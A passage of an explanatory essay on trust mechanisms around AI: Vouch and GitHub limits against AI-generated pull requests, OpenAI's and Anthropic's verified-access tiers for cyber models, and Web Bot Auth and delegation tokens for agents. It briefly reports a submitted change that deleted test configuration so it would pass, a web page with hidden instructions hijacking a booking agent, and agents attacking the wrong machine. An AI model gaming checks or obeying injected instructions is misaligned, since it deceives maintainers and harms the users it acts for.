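The vouch only gets Maya a review, so a careless vouch wastes some of the reviewers' time but doesn't by itself let bad code in. A project can apply the same check to issues, but then newcomers need somewhere else to introduce themselves, such as a discussion forum.

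Now suppose Maya starts sending batches of changes that she hasn't read. A maintainer comments "denounce @maya Submitted AI slop", and her line in the file becomes "-github:maya Submitted AI slop". Vouch can also read other projects' lists. If a second project imports this one, its script can close Maya's next pull request there, although nobody on that project has ever dealt with her. A single comment, fair or not, can therefore shut her out of every project that imports the list and acts on its denouncements. Vouches can be imported too, so a project that imports ten lists lets ten other groups of maintainers put strangers in its review queue.

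A language model can write a friendly introduction as easily as it writes a patch, which limits what a vouch can prove. Hashimoto makes only a modest claim for the system. The FAQ quoted by It's FOSS says getting a vouch should be easy and the aim is to stop "low-effort drive-by contributions". Even so, the maintainer reads one paragraph instead of several hundred lines of code, and the project can revoke the contributor's standing. The delay would annoy someone who opens accounts in bulk, but probably not a patient person with one agent.

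Ghostty is the best-documented user of Vouch. In September 2026 Robles and German still listed it as open to vouched contributors only. It also requires each pull request to address an issue the maintainers have already accepted, and it allows AI assistance under certain conditions, according to *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026). Enough other projects have copied the file format that rosslazer built a crawler, described in *Show HN*, that collects VOUCHED.td files across GitHub and gives each user a score. But this interest doesn't show that Vouch works, and Robles and German describe Ghostty's rule without measuring its effect on the queue or on the quality of merged code. The case for Vouch therefore still depends mainly on the reasoning behind it.

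Some projects go further. Robles and German found that OpenAI's coding tool Codex accepts outside code by invitation only, and the web browser Ladybird accepts no public pull requests. Both still welcome bug reports and analysis.

### GitHub's own controls

GitHub has added several controls that don't require a project to install anything. Chiang dates most of them:

| In 2026 | What maintainers can do |
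|---|---|
| By 12 February | Let only collaborators (people the project has added as members) open pull requests, or turn pull requests off |
| 17 June | Limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, with a list of exempt contributors |
| 29 June | Let only collaborators open issues |
| 28 October | Exempt accounts automatically if they are old enough or have had enough pull requests merged in that repository |

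Since August, an organisation can set one pull request limit for all its repositories (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). The October exemptions are a kind of credential that a contributor gets automatically, through past work or by having an old account.

Maintainers like the limits. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes a developer of AutoGPT, an AI agent project, who says the limits have made the team want to review pull requests again. GitHub chose its testimonials, though, and gives no figures for time saved. Raskin and colleagues' data suggest that a limit would miss much of the slop. The 1,786 flagged requests came from 1,074 accounts, and the typical account had sent one. A limit stops someone from sending ten requests at once, but it doesn't stop a thousand people from sending one each. It also doesn't stop someone from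 sending one request to each of several hundred projects, which GitHub acknowledges and says it is trying to address.

In February GitHub was also considering criteria-based gates, rules a pull request would have to meet before anyone could open it. Its main example was requiring a link to an existing issue. The roadmap it published with the limits in June didn't mention that rule. The rule might not have helped much, because two-thirds of the slop requests that Raskin and colleagues examined already linked to an issue. Ghostty's rule is stricter because a maintainer must have accepted the issue first.

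### Linux sign-offs and Advogato

Open source had formal ways of vouching long before language models. Since 2004, contributors to Linux have added a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to each change to certify that they wrote the code or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's licence. A maintainer who passes the change on adds another line, so the finished change lists the people who handled it. The line is ordinary text rather than a digital signature, and it doesn't certify the code's quality.

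AI has made even this limited promise harder to keep. According to *You can contribute if you* (2026), some projects that ban AI-generated code argue that nobody can know where a model's output came from, so no contributor can honestly certify it.

Advogato, a community site for free-software developers that Raph Levien started in 1999, dealt with a problem that sign-offs ignore. Members certified one another. If every certified account became a full member, then one careless certification could let in an attacker, who could open 1,000 fake accounts and certify them all. Levien's trust metric limited the damage by treating trust as something that flows through a network:

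1. The site's operators choose a few accounts they trust, called the seed.
2. Every account gets a capacity, which is larger for accounts closer to the seed.
3. Units of trust flow out from the seed along the certifications, and no account can handle more units than its capacity. An account needs to keep one unit to be accepted, and can pass the others on.
4. The program finds the flow that gets the most accounts accepted.

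Suppose Ann has a capacity of 4 and certifies one of the fake accounts by mistake. She keeps one unit, so at most three can reach the fakes, and at most three of the 1,000 get in. The fakes can certify each other as often as they like, but this creates no new units, because every unit they receive must come through an honest member who was fooled. In general:

fake accounts accepted ≤ sum of (capacity − 1) over the members who were fooled

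If the attacker also fools Ben, who has a capacity of 6, the limit becomes 3 + 5 = 8. The attacker can get more fakes in by fooling more of the honest people, or ones closer to the seed, but not by opening more accounts.

The metric limits how many fake accounts get in, but not how much harm each one can do. This works against slop, where the damage grows with the number of accounts, but not against sabotage, where one trusted account can be enough, as in the xz backdoor.

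Within a single project, Vouch has a simpler defence. Fake accounts can't vouch for each other, so each one needs a maintainer's comment. But Vouch sets no capacities, and importing lists increases the number of people whose mistakes can affect the project. Rosslazer's index would be easier to cheat if projects used it to approve contributors automatically, as its author plans. It gives more weight to vouches from repositories with more stars, GitHub's version of a "like". An attacker could set up repositories, buy stars for them and vouch for any number of accounts. The index just adds up vouches, so it has no limit like Advogato's to stop this.

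### Triage instead of trust

The rival proposal is to have software sort contributions by their content, regardless of who sent them. In February, GitHub suggested automated triage that would compare each pull request with the project's written guidelines and show maintainers the most promising ones first. Like any content inspection, this would let newcomers get a good fix through without anyone vouching for them.

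curl shows that this can work. Its pull requests are still open to everyone, and Chiang reports that no human needs to look at one until it has passed all 200 of the project's automated test jobs. AI reviewers then comment on the code, and Stenberg says that merges would be worse without them. But the maintainers still review every change: "They help us, they don't replace us."

Many maintainers reply that contributors can use the same tools. Someone can have an agent rewrite a change until every check passes, which shows that the change satisfies the checks and little else. Some don't even bother with that. Raskin and colleagues found one pull request that had removed the configuration for the project's tests so that it would pass. (A project can prevent this by running the checks from a copy that the contributor can't edit.)

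Automated checks also miss many of the reasons maintainers reject changes. Among the slop pull requests for which maintainers gave a reason, Raskin and colleagues counted 42 that failed to build, which a machine can easily detect, 92 that the maintainer considered pointless, and 46 that fixed a fault that never occurs in practice or added a feature nobody had discussed. Another 76 duplicated an open pull request. A good AI reviewer could catch most of the duplicates and perhaps the imaginary faults, so this argument will probably get weaker as AI reviewers improve. But maintainers still have to decide whether they want a feature and are willing to maintain it for years. At Ghostty, they decide this when they accept the issue, before anyone has written the code.

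## The case for verifying the users of dual-use models

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives an example of a dual-use request, "find vulnerabilities in my code". A developer might type this to fix security holes, and so might someone who has stolen a company's code and wants to break in. A filter that checks only the request has to treat both users the same way, so it will either block the developer or help the thief.

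If the company knows something about who is asking, it can treat them differently. Suppose 10,000 people send the request and 100 of them are attackers. If the company answers everyone, it helps 99 defenders for each attacker. Now suppose 60 per cent of the defenders get a credential, but only 2 per cent of the attackers do. If the company answers only credential holders, it helps 5,940 defenders and 2 attackers, or 2,970 defenders for each attacker. In general:

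defenders per attacker among the verified = defenders per attacker overall × (share of defenders verified ÷ share of attackers verified)

In this example, there are 99 × (0.6 ÷ 0.02) = 2,970 verified defenders for each verified attacker. If helping one attacker did as much harm as helping 1,000 defenders did good, answering everyone would be a mistake, but answering only verified users would be worthwhile. These numbers are invented, and the argument depends heavily on the fraction in brackets. If attackers get credentials as easily as defenders do, the fraction equals 1 and the check achieves nothing. Even in this favourable example, the company turns away 3,960 defenders.

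Verification also can't stop attackers from using another developer's model. OpenAI expected many models with strong hacking skills to become widely available soon, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. So restricting the best models probably gives defenders a head start at most, and they benefit only if they use that time to fix vulnerabilities.

### How OpenAI's scheme developed

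OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, for users of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (Willison, 2026), individuals could prove their identity with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed. In return, OpenAI's safeguards interrupted their security work less often. OpenAI still prohibited stealing data, making or deploying malware, and testing systems destructively or without permission. Security teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

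An ID check confirms a user's name but doesn't rule out criminals. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced additional tiers for people willing to show that they worked in cyber defence. Users in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. It went first to vetted security companies, other organisations and researchers. OpenAI warned that it might restrict customers whose data arrangements prevent it from seeing how they use the model. Individuals could verify themselves online, while companies applied through an account representative, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026).

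By May, OpenAI offered three levels of access, which its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrated with sample answers. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, and vetted defenders got the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group that passed stronger checks could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises someone to attack its systems.

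One prompt asked for a working demonstration of a published security hole in React, a popular tool for building websites. With standard safeguards, OpenAI's system flagged the chat, or the model declined and offered to help find vulnerable versions instead. For a vetted defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the attack, a practice server to try it on, and instructions. A second prompt asked the model to run the attack on a live website. GPT-5.5 refused even the vetted defender, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool and tested it on the practice server.

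OpenAI said its safeguards would still stop vetted users from stealing passwords, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems. But the second prompt named a website and not its owner, and a domain name doesn't show whether the user has permission to attack the site. At this level OpenAI was relying mostly on its checks of the customer. It acknowledged that wider access would require more confidence about which systems people were targeting and whether they had authorisation.

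The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in June, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue gives users GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, without the system that screens security requests, but the model's training still makes it refuse some of these requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. Both tiers require identity checks, account security, monitoring and a legal declaration, and limit users to approved purposes.

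OpenAI tested how often each set-up completed advanced requests, such as getting past a login system or combining several security holes into one attack. It also published responses to a prompt for a Mac program that would read a browser's protected cookies without the usual permission prompt. (Cookies can keep someone logged in to a website, so a thief would like such a program too.)

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed | Cookie prompt |
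|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% | Refused |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% | Refused |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% | Refused |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% | Answered |

Blue approval made almost no difference on these requests, but it is meant for everyday defensive work such as analysing malware, which this test didn't measure. GPT-5.6-Cyber, by contrast, refused so few requests that nearly all the protection had to come from vetting its users and monitoring what they did.

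By late November, the rules had tightened again. OpenAI accepted applications for Red only from organisations and required separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on the newer GPT-6.2 models, which required Red. An independent researcher with Blue approval therefore faced the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 as someone with no approval. Approved customers also have to switch Daybreak on before it affects a request, and they can't resell it or build it into products for their own customers.

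### When hardware keys became compulsory

A credential that unlocks a less restricted model is worth stealing, so OpenAI also tightened its login rules. Reports differ on when this happened because there were two rules. The earlier one, in OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, applied from 1 June to individuals using the most permissive models. It required a security setting that accepted passkeys stored in software. A passkey is a private key that signs a login request. The signature works only for the genuine website, so a fake login page can't reuse it.

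The later rule requires a physical key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gives the starting date as 1 September and says that individuals who don't comply return to standard access. Yubico (2026), which makes such keys, announced that day that the requirement was live for all members. But OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October, and organisations follow a separate process.

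Individuals need a paid plan and two secure ways to sign in, at least one of them a certified physical key whose private key can't be copied. When someone registers a physical key, it sends OpenAI proof of which key model it is, so a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count as the physical key. Anyone who switches off the security setting can lose access and has to verify their identity again. These requirements don't prevent misuse by the key's owner.

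### Anthropic's route to three tiers

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the aim as giving defenders time to find and fix security holes before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the project launched with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, and that Anthropic added 150 organisations in June. Around then, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that, as far as the company knew, no AI developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release.

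Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program was a separate scheme for its less capable Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided risky work into dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability to test it, and work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware. Approval unblocked only the dual-use work.

In August, Anthropic also tried restricting what users receive. Customers on its Enterprise plans could have Mythos 5 scan their code and return a list of security holes with suggested patches, but the scan didn't let them prompt the model directly. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access, which is plausible because a user can't steer the model towards building an attack. However, a description of a hole still helps an attacker if someone else's server runs the same code.

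In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, which include both Mythos and the less capable models. Glasswing members move into the highest one, according to Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. By December the two companies' tiers compared roughly as follows:

| Tier | Who can apply | Main evidence | Main use |
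|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity check and hardware key for individuals; review of an organisation and its plans | Defensive work |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate review and approval | Advanced testing and vulnerability research |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business registration, and a description of the work | Malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities |
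| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Proof of professional testing, background checks | Penetration testing, writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems; review with the US government | Testing power grids, flight systems and the like |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) is much more specific about the evidence applicants need than anything OpenAI has published. A penetration-testing firm applying for Red Team Access can show a recent credit for a published vulnerability, an industry accreditation, or full membership of FIRST, an international body of incident-response teams. A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference or similar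 document. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and usually won't accept a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile.

OpenAI asks organisations about their security skills and planned work, but it also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That is hard to reconcile with the "clear, objective criteria" that OpenAI promised in April. A detailed list of criteria would help honest firms prepare, but impostors could also use it to learn what they need to acquire. They could meet a company-age requirement by registering a shell company and waiting a year. Requiring applicants to have found a real vulnerability would exclude unskilled impostors, but not skilled attackers.

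Both companies limit customers to work they have permission to do, mostly on the customers' own systems. Anthropic will consider a separate application from a firm that wants to serve clients, for example by having its staff run the model and hand over a finished report. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage, among other things, in every tier.

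Anthropic checked the boundaries between tiers with CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked every task for users outside the programme and 46 of 50 under Defense Access. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as without safeguards. As with OpenAI's Red tier, the safeguards would do little to stop an attacker who got through the vetting from using the model for tasks like these.

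Cybersecurity approval doesn't extend to biology. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards on in every tier, so a verified penetration tester gets no extra help with toxicology. OpenAI has had a comparable scheme for biology since 2025, when it invited vetted life-science and biodefence organisations, in the GPT-5 system card, to apply for a less restricted version. The argument is the same as for cybersecurity, but the check may have to be far stricter, because the earlier example's ratio of 2,970 defenders per attacker would be far too low if a single attacker could start an epidemic.

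### Inspection after approval

Both companies still inspect what verified users do. OpenAI warns that its systems may block an approved customer's request or send it to another model. Anthropic's programme normally requires customers to let the company keep their data, and people may review exchanges that its automated systems flag. So some of the inspection moves to after the answer, when the company can look at a pattern of requests instead of judging one at a time.

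Verifying identity makes this later inspection more useful, because a banned user can open another anonymous account in minutes but would find it harder to pass a document check under another identity.

Some customers don't want an AI company to keep their prompts, which may describe unpatched vulnerabilities in their own systems. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a planned compromise that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Eligible organisations will be able to store the data in cloud systems they control. Meanwhile, Anthropic lets customers with an existing exemption from data retention use the programme without having their data retained.

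Vetting the user also doesn't ensure that the model behaves. OpenAI notes that models with reduced safeguards can cause harm through misalignment as well as misuse, and an honest defender's agent might attack the wrong machine. OpenAI encourages Daybreak customers to use a mode in which automated review checks risky actions before the agent takes them, and to keep agents away from live systems and the open internet. In *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026), Alex Goller of the security company Illumio says that controls on what an agent can reach have to be in the customer's own network.

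Goller also says that responders at the AI company Hugging Face couldn't use frontier models during a security incident. Defenders in an emergency may not have time to apply for access. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, but high demand is delaying the Red Team decisions. Organisations that expect to need these tools should therefore apply before an incident.

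### Results so far

Some evidence suggests that verified defenders use their access. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to The Hacker News, and Anthropic considers this an undercount because only some partners answered its survey. But the head start matters only if people fix the vulnerabilities, and Todd notes that fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many they had patched. Using a separate dataset, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings reported by Anthropic, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

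There is much less evidence about the vetting. In August many defenders were still getting frequent refusals from leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The companies' published tests measure responses to advanced or offensive requests, not how often safeguards interrupt a verified defender's ordinary work. Anthropic said over the summer that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake. OpenAI withdrew access from some individual Blue users after finding a technical fault in its verification process, and asked them to reapply. It didn't say how many users lost access.

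Neither company appears to have published its approval rate or the number of verified users it has caught misusing a model. Without these figures, outsiders can't estimate how much harder it is for an attacker than a defender to get a credential. Even a count of known abusers would leave out the undetected ones.

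## The case for signed AI agents

An AI company can ask a customer for a passport before giving them access to a model, but a website can rarely ask that of its visitors. Machines make more than 57 per cent of web requests, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). Some index pages for search engines, some test stolen passwords, and some are AI agents comparing flights or buying shoes for a person. A shop probably wants to admit the search engines and shoe buyers but block the password testers, so it needs a way to tell them apart.

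### Why websites could not recognise bots

Websites have mostly relied on two clues to identify visitors. One is the user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser or bot names its own software. Anyone can type any name there, so a scraper can give the name of Google's crawler. Many honest agents are also hard to identify this way, because they drive a real copy of Chrome and give Chrome's name so that pages display properly.

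The other clue is the network address a request comes from, which a site can compare with a list published by the bot's operator. Addresses are harder to fake than names, but VPN users share them, several companies may rent machines behind the same one, and cloud providers reassign them. An operator could buy its own block of addresses, but that is expensive, and Meunier and Major (2026) warn in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner.

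An operator could also agree on a secret password with each website, but an agent that might visit any site on the internet would need millions of passwords.

### How Web Bot Auth works

In May 2025 Cloudflare, a company that filters and delivers traffic for many websites, proposed that bots sign their requests. The scheme is now called Web Bot Auth, and it works like this:

1. The operator makes a key pair and keeps the private key secret.
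2. It publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed place on a domain it controls.
3. Before sending a request, the agent's software signs a few facts about it. It attaches the signature in headers, the lines of information that accompany every web request.
4. The site reads which directory the request names, fetches the public key and keeps a copy for next time.
5. The site checks that the signature fits, that the request was meant for this site and that it hasn't expired.
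6. The site decides whether to serve the request, slow it down, charge for it or refuse it.

A company such as Cloudflare can do the checking for a site. Cloudflare asks operators to register their directories before it treats their bots as verified.

Suppose an agent run by travelbot.example asks airline.example for a list of flights. The times below come from an example in Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* documentation.

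| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| @authority | airline.example | The site the request is for |
| Signature-Agent | The secure web address of travelbot.example | Where to find the public key |
| created | 1735689600 | Signing time, in seconds since the start of 1970 (midnight UTC on 1 January 2025) |
| expires | 1735693200 | 3,600 seconds later, so 1 a.m. |
| keyid | A hash of the public key | Which key in the directory to use |
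| tag | web-bot-auth | Keeps signatures made for other purposes from counting |
| nonce | A random string | Optional; lets a site notice if the same request arrives twice |
| Signature | A long string of characters | The result of signing all the fields above |

The airline's server writes out the same fields from the request it received and tests the signature against them. If a thief finds a copy of the request in a log file and sends it to bank.example, the bank's server fills in its own name as the destination, so the text no longer matches what the agent signed and the check fails. Changing the expiry time also makes the check fail. The thief can therefore reuse the request only at airline.example and only until 1 a.m. Cloudflare notes that a lifetime of a minute is often enough. With that setting, a thief who took five minutes to find the log would be too late to reuse the request.

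Within that minute, the thief could attach the copied signature to a different request to the same airline, perhaps one that cancels a booking, because this signature covers the destination but not the page or the action. Agents can prevent this by also signing the page's path, the type of request and a hash of the request's contents, but Meunier and Major leave all of these optional. A site can also refuse any nonce it has seen before, although Rijo reports that Cloudflare doesn't check for repeats. Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, worried that the signatures might not be secure enough and proposed tying each one to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copy sent over another connection would fail.

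The site also has to store each key together with the directory it came from. Otherwise an attacker could publish a key on their own domain, wait for the site to store it, and then sign requests that name Google's directory. The site would find the key already stored, skip fetching Google's directory, and attribute the attacker's traffic to Google.

A valid digital signature doesn't show that travelbot.example is honest. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest bots that want sites to recognise them, so they don't try to stop an operator from abandoning a name and starting again under a new one.

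### Drafts and early signers

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) approved a working group on bot authentication in October 2025. The group's charter (IETF, *Web Bot Auth*) set April 2026 as the date for submitting the main specifications for approval, but the group did not adopt Meunier and Major's text as a working draft until 1 September. A companion draft by Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, would let an operator publish a card stating what its agent is for and how many requests to expect.

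Companies started using the protocol long before that, and the versions now differ. The September draft requires a new format for the header that names the directory. According to its documentation, Cloudflare accepts only the old format, so a bot that follows the draft exactly will fail Cloudflare's check.

OpenAI signs the requests of its ChatGPT agent. Amazon signs browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. It uses one key for the whole service but plans separate keys for each customer. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls this experimental and advises sites to keep checking addresses first. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta started signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October, but that few carry a signature so far. Visa and Mastercard have built schemes for agent payments on the same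 foundation. For now, a missing signature is weak evidence against a visitor, even one that claims to come from a company that signs.

### A company's bot and a user's agent

Cloudflare sorts the automated visitors it recognises into verified bots and signed agents. A verified bot works for the company that runs it. For example, OpenAI's GPTBot fetches pages for OpenAI. A signed agent generally takes its instructions from a user, such as someone who asks ChatGPT's agent to find a cheap flight to New York. In *The age of agents*, Lee names ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as the first in this group.

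The same software can count as a signed agent or a verified bot. Cloudflare classes its remote browser service, which customers rent and control, as a signed agent. Its own URL Scanner runs on the same service but counts as a verified bot, because Cloudflare directs it and gives it a separate signature.

The distinction matters when something goes wrong. If GPTBot requests too many pages, the site can limit GPTBot and complain to OpenAI. If one user of a shopping agent tests stolen cards, the signature identifies only the agent's operator, and blocking the operator also blocks all its other customers. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how sites lose sight of the user and announces a coalition to work on standards for the problem. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that, in the meantime, Cloudflare's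 customers can use a "Hashed User ID" to act against a single account behind a shared agent.

### Proving who authorised an agent

Even if the airline knows which account is behind a request, it still doesn't know what the account's owner agreed to. Web Bot Auth leaves this out by design. Meunier and Major give an example in which Alice's agent signs a request and a remote browser adds its own signature on top. The two signatures prove that the browser forwarded something the agent had signed, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

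In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues propose a way to record the permission itself. They build on OAuth, which lets a user connect an app to their calendar without giving the app their password. The calendar company asks the user to approve the connection, then issues a token, a piece of data that lets the app do only certain things. The proposal also uses OpenID Connect, which adds proof of who the user is.

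Suppose Priya wants an agent to book a flight to Lisbon on 14 March for no more than £200:

1. Priya logs in with an identity provider, which issues a signed token identifying her.
2. The agent has a token of its own, which identifies it and can describe what it is able to do.
3. A third token, for delegation, refers to the first two. It states that this agent may book this flight for Priya, up to £200, until Friday.
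4. The airline checks the signatures and the expiry date, and makes sure the booking is within the limits.
5. The airline keeps a record, so that if Priya later disputes the charge, both sides can look up what she allowed.

This protects Priya even if somebody hijacks her agent. A web page with hidden instructions might cause it to request a £900 ticket. The agent's signature would be valid, since the agent did send the request, but the airline would refuse because the permission stops at £200. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for executives, likewise says the check is there for hijacked agents, since a well-behaved agent would stay within its permission anyway.

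Writing the permission down is the hard part. People tend to give agents instructions like "find me something cheap", which an airline's server can't enforce. South and colleagues suggest translating such instructions into structured rules that someone can audit. But if the translation mistakenly sets Priya's limit at £2,000, all the signatures will still be valid, and the airline will sell her a ticket that costs far more than she wanted to spend.

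None of this has a settled standard yet. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes sessions on identifying agents in three groups at the IETF's November meeting. She also asks why sites want to identify agents and what that means for the people behind them. An airline needs Priya's name whether or not she uses an agent, but a newspaper doesn't. If her agent presented the same token at every site, the sites could combine their records of what she reads. For this reason, Meunier and Major advise against tying a signing key to an individual.

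Some engineers want to avoid names altogether. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a system that lets a site recognise wanted traffic and limit its rate without linking a request to a particular sender. Privacy Pass, a standard, already does something similar for people. A visitor who has passed a check receives tokens that prove it, and nobody can connect a token to an earlier visit. This anonymity makes misuse harder to stop. In an example from Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), a client receives 100 tokens and starts to overload a site after using one or two, and the issuer can't cancel the rest.

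### Decentralised identifiers

In Web Bot Auth, an agent's name is a web address, so whoever controls the domain controls the name. A developer whose agent runs on someone else's platform may have to use the platform's name, and would lose it if they moved the agent elsewhere.

A decentralised identifier, or DID, is meant to avoid this. It is a string that leads to a document listing the holder's public keys. Depending on the type of DID, the document may be stored on a blockchain, on an ordinary website or in the identifier itself. To check an agent, a site looks up the document and sends the agent a random number to sign. Other parties can issue verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about the identifier. For example, an auditor might certify that the agent passed a security test, and the agent can show that certificate anywhere. AgentDID is a proposal to give AI agents DIDs.

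This lets an agent change hosts and keep its name and certificates, at least if its identifier doesn't depend on a domain. But the site's job gets harder, because it has to support each type of identifier it wants to accept and decide which auditors to believe. Choosing auditors is the same problem as choosing issuers, but with many more candidates. With Web Bot Auth, a site only has to fetch a file from a domain, which every web server can already do.

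Neither scheme makes a new name trustworthy. An attacker can generate a thousand DIDs in a second, though registering a thousand domains would cost some money. I expect Web Bot Auth to be enough for an agent that visits ordinary websites. DIDs seem more useful where agents from many organisations deal directly with each other and no platform can name them all.

### What signing makes possible

The best argument for signed agents is that a site can hold the right party responsible and allow exactly what someone authorised. Suppose a shopping agent sends a small shop 10,000 requests overnight. If the shop knows only the IP address, it can block everyone who uses that address or put up with the traffic. A signature lets it slow down only the agent's operator. An identifier for the user lets it slow down a single customer, and a delegation token lets it refuse a purchase the customer never approved.

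Signatures help honest operators too. If a scraper uses a search engine's name today, the search engine may get the blame. Once sites expect that search engine to sign its requests, they can spot the impostor. A signature also lets a site recognize a party it has dealt with before, which Meunier and Major list as the first aim of their protocol.

Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that signing will show a site which agent is making a request but not whether to allow it. That is correct, and the designers agree, since authentication and authorisation are separate steps. A site that has never heard of travelbot.example learns little from its first valid signature, but after a thousand signed requests it can judge the agent by its past behaviour.

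### Bots that do not sign

The more serious problem is that hostile bots can leave the signature off. The IETF group's charter excludes techniques for distinguishing bots that don't take part from human visitors, and Meunier and Major insist that a site can't infer anything about a sender from a missing signature. So if a site treats unsigned visitors as it did before, an attacker loses nothing by staying unsigned.

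Suppose a site gets 1,000 requests: 300 from people, 200 from honest bots and 500 from hostile bots. All the honest bots sign their requests. The site could refuse every unsigned request, which would block the 500 from hostile bots but also the 300 from people, whose browsers don't sign them.

The reply is that sites don't have to refuse all unsigned traffic, because they already block unsigned visitors that look automated or make them solve puzzles. Suppose a site receives 500 requests from hostile bots, 200 from honest bots and 300 from people, and its detector catches 80 per cent of bots and wrongly flags 5 per cent of people. Without signatures, the site blocks 400 requests from hostile bots, 160 from honest bots and 15 from people. If the honest bots sign their requests and the site lets them skip the detector, all 200 of their requests get through, and the site still blocks 400 requests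 from hostile bots and 15 from people.

Signing therefore keeps honest bots from being blocked but doesn't itself catch any more hostile ones. It may help indirectly, because a site that no longer risks blocking good bots can use a stricter detector, but that detector would also wrongly flag more human visitors. Whether identity checks reduce attacks in practice has to be measured.

This reply also explains why honest operators would sign. According to IETF meeting slides on agents and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots, agents are "guilty by association" because they are automation, and will need special treatment to succeed. Cloudflare already promises some in *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* (2025): verified bots won't face its usual challenges, while a request that fails the signature check goes back to ordinary bot detection. This requires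 no new penalty, though it gives Cloudflare a good deal of say over which bots get the better treatment.

I find the reply convincing for large crawlers and cloud agents, but much weaker for agents that run in a person's own browser. Loosemore warns that such an agent may look to a site just like an ordinary logged-in customer. If detectors can't spot these agents, hostile ones can also hide among human visitors, and the site's 80 per cent starts to fall. Site owners may then be tempted to demand an account or a signature from everybody, which would hurt small crawlers, archives and anonymous readers.

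Loosemore proposes limiting the action itself in such cases. A bank can cap transfers, ask the customer to confirm anything unusual, send a receipt and allow time to undo a mistake. These precautions work the same way whether the request came from a person, a signed agent or an unsigned one.

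## The case for attesting how models are built and run

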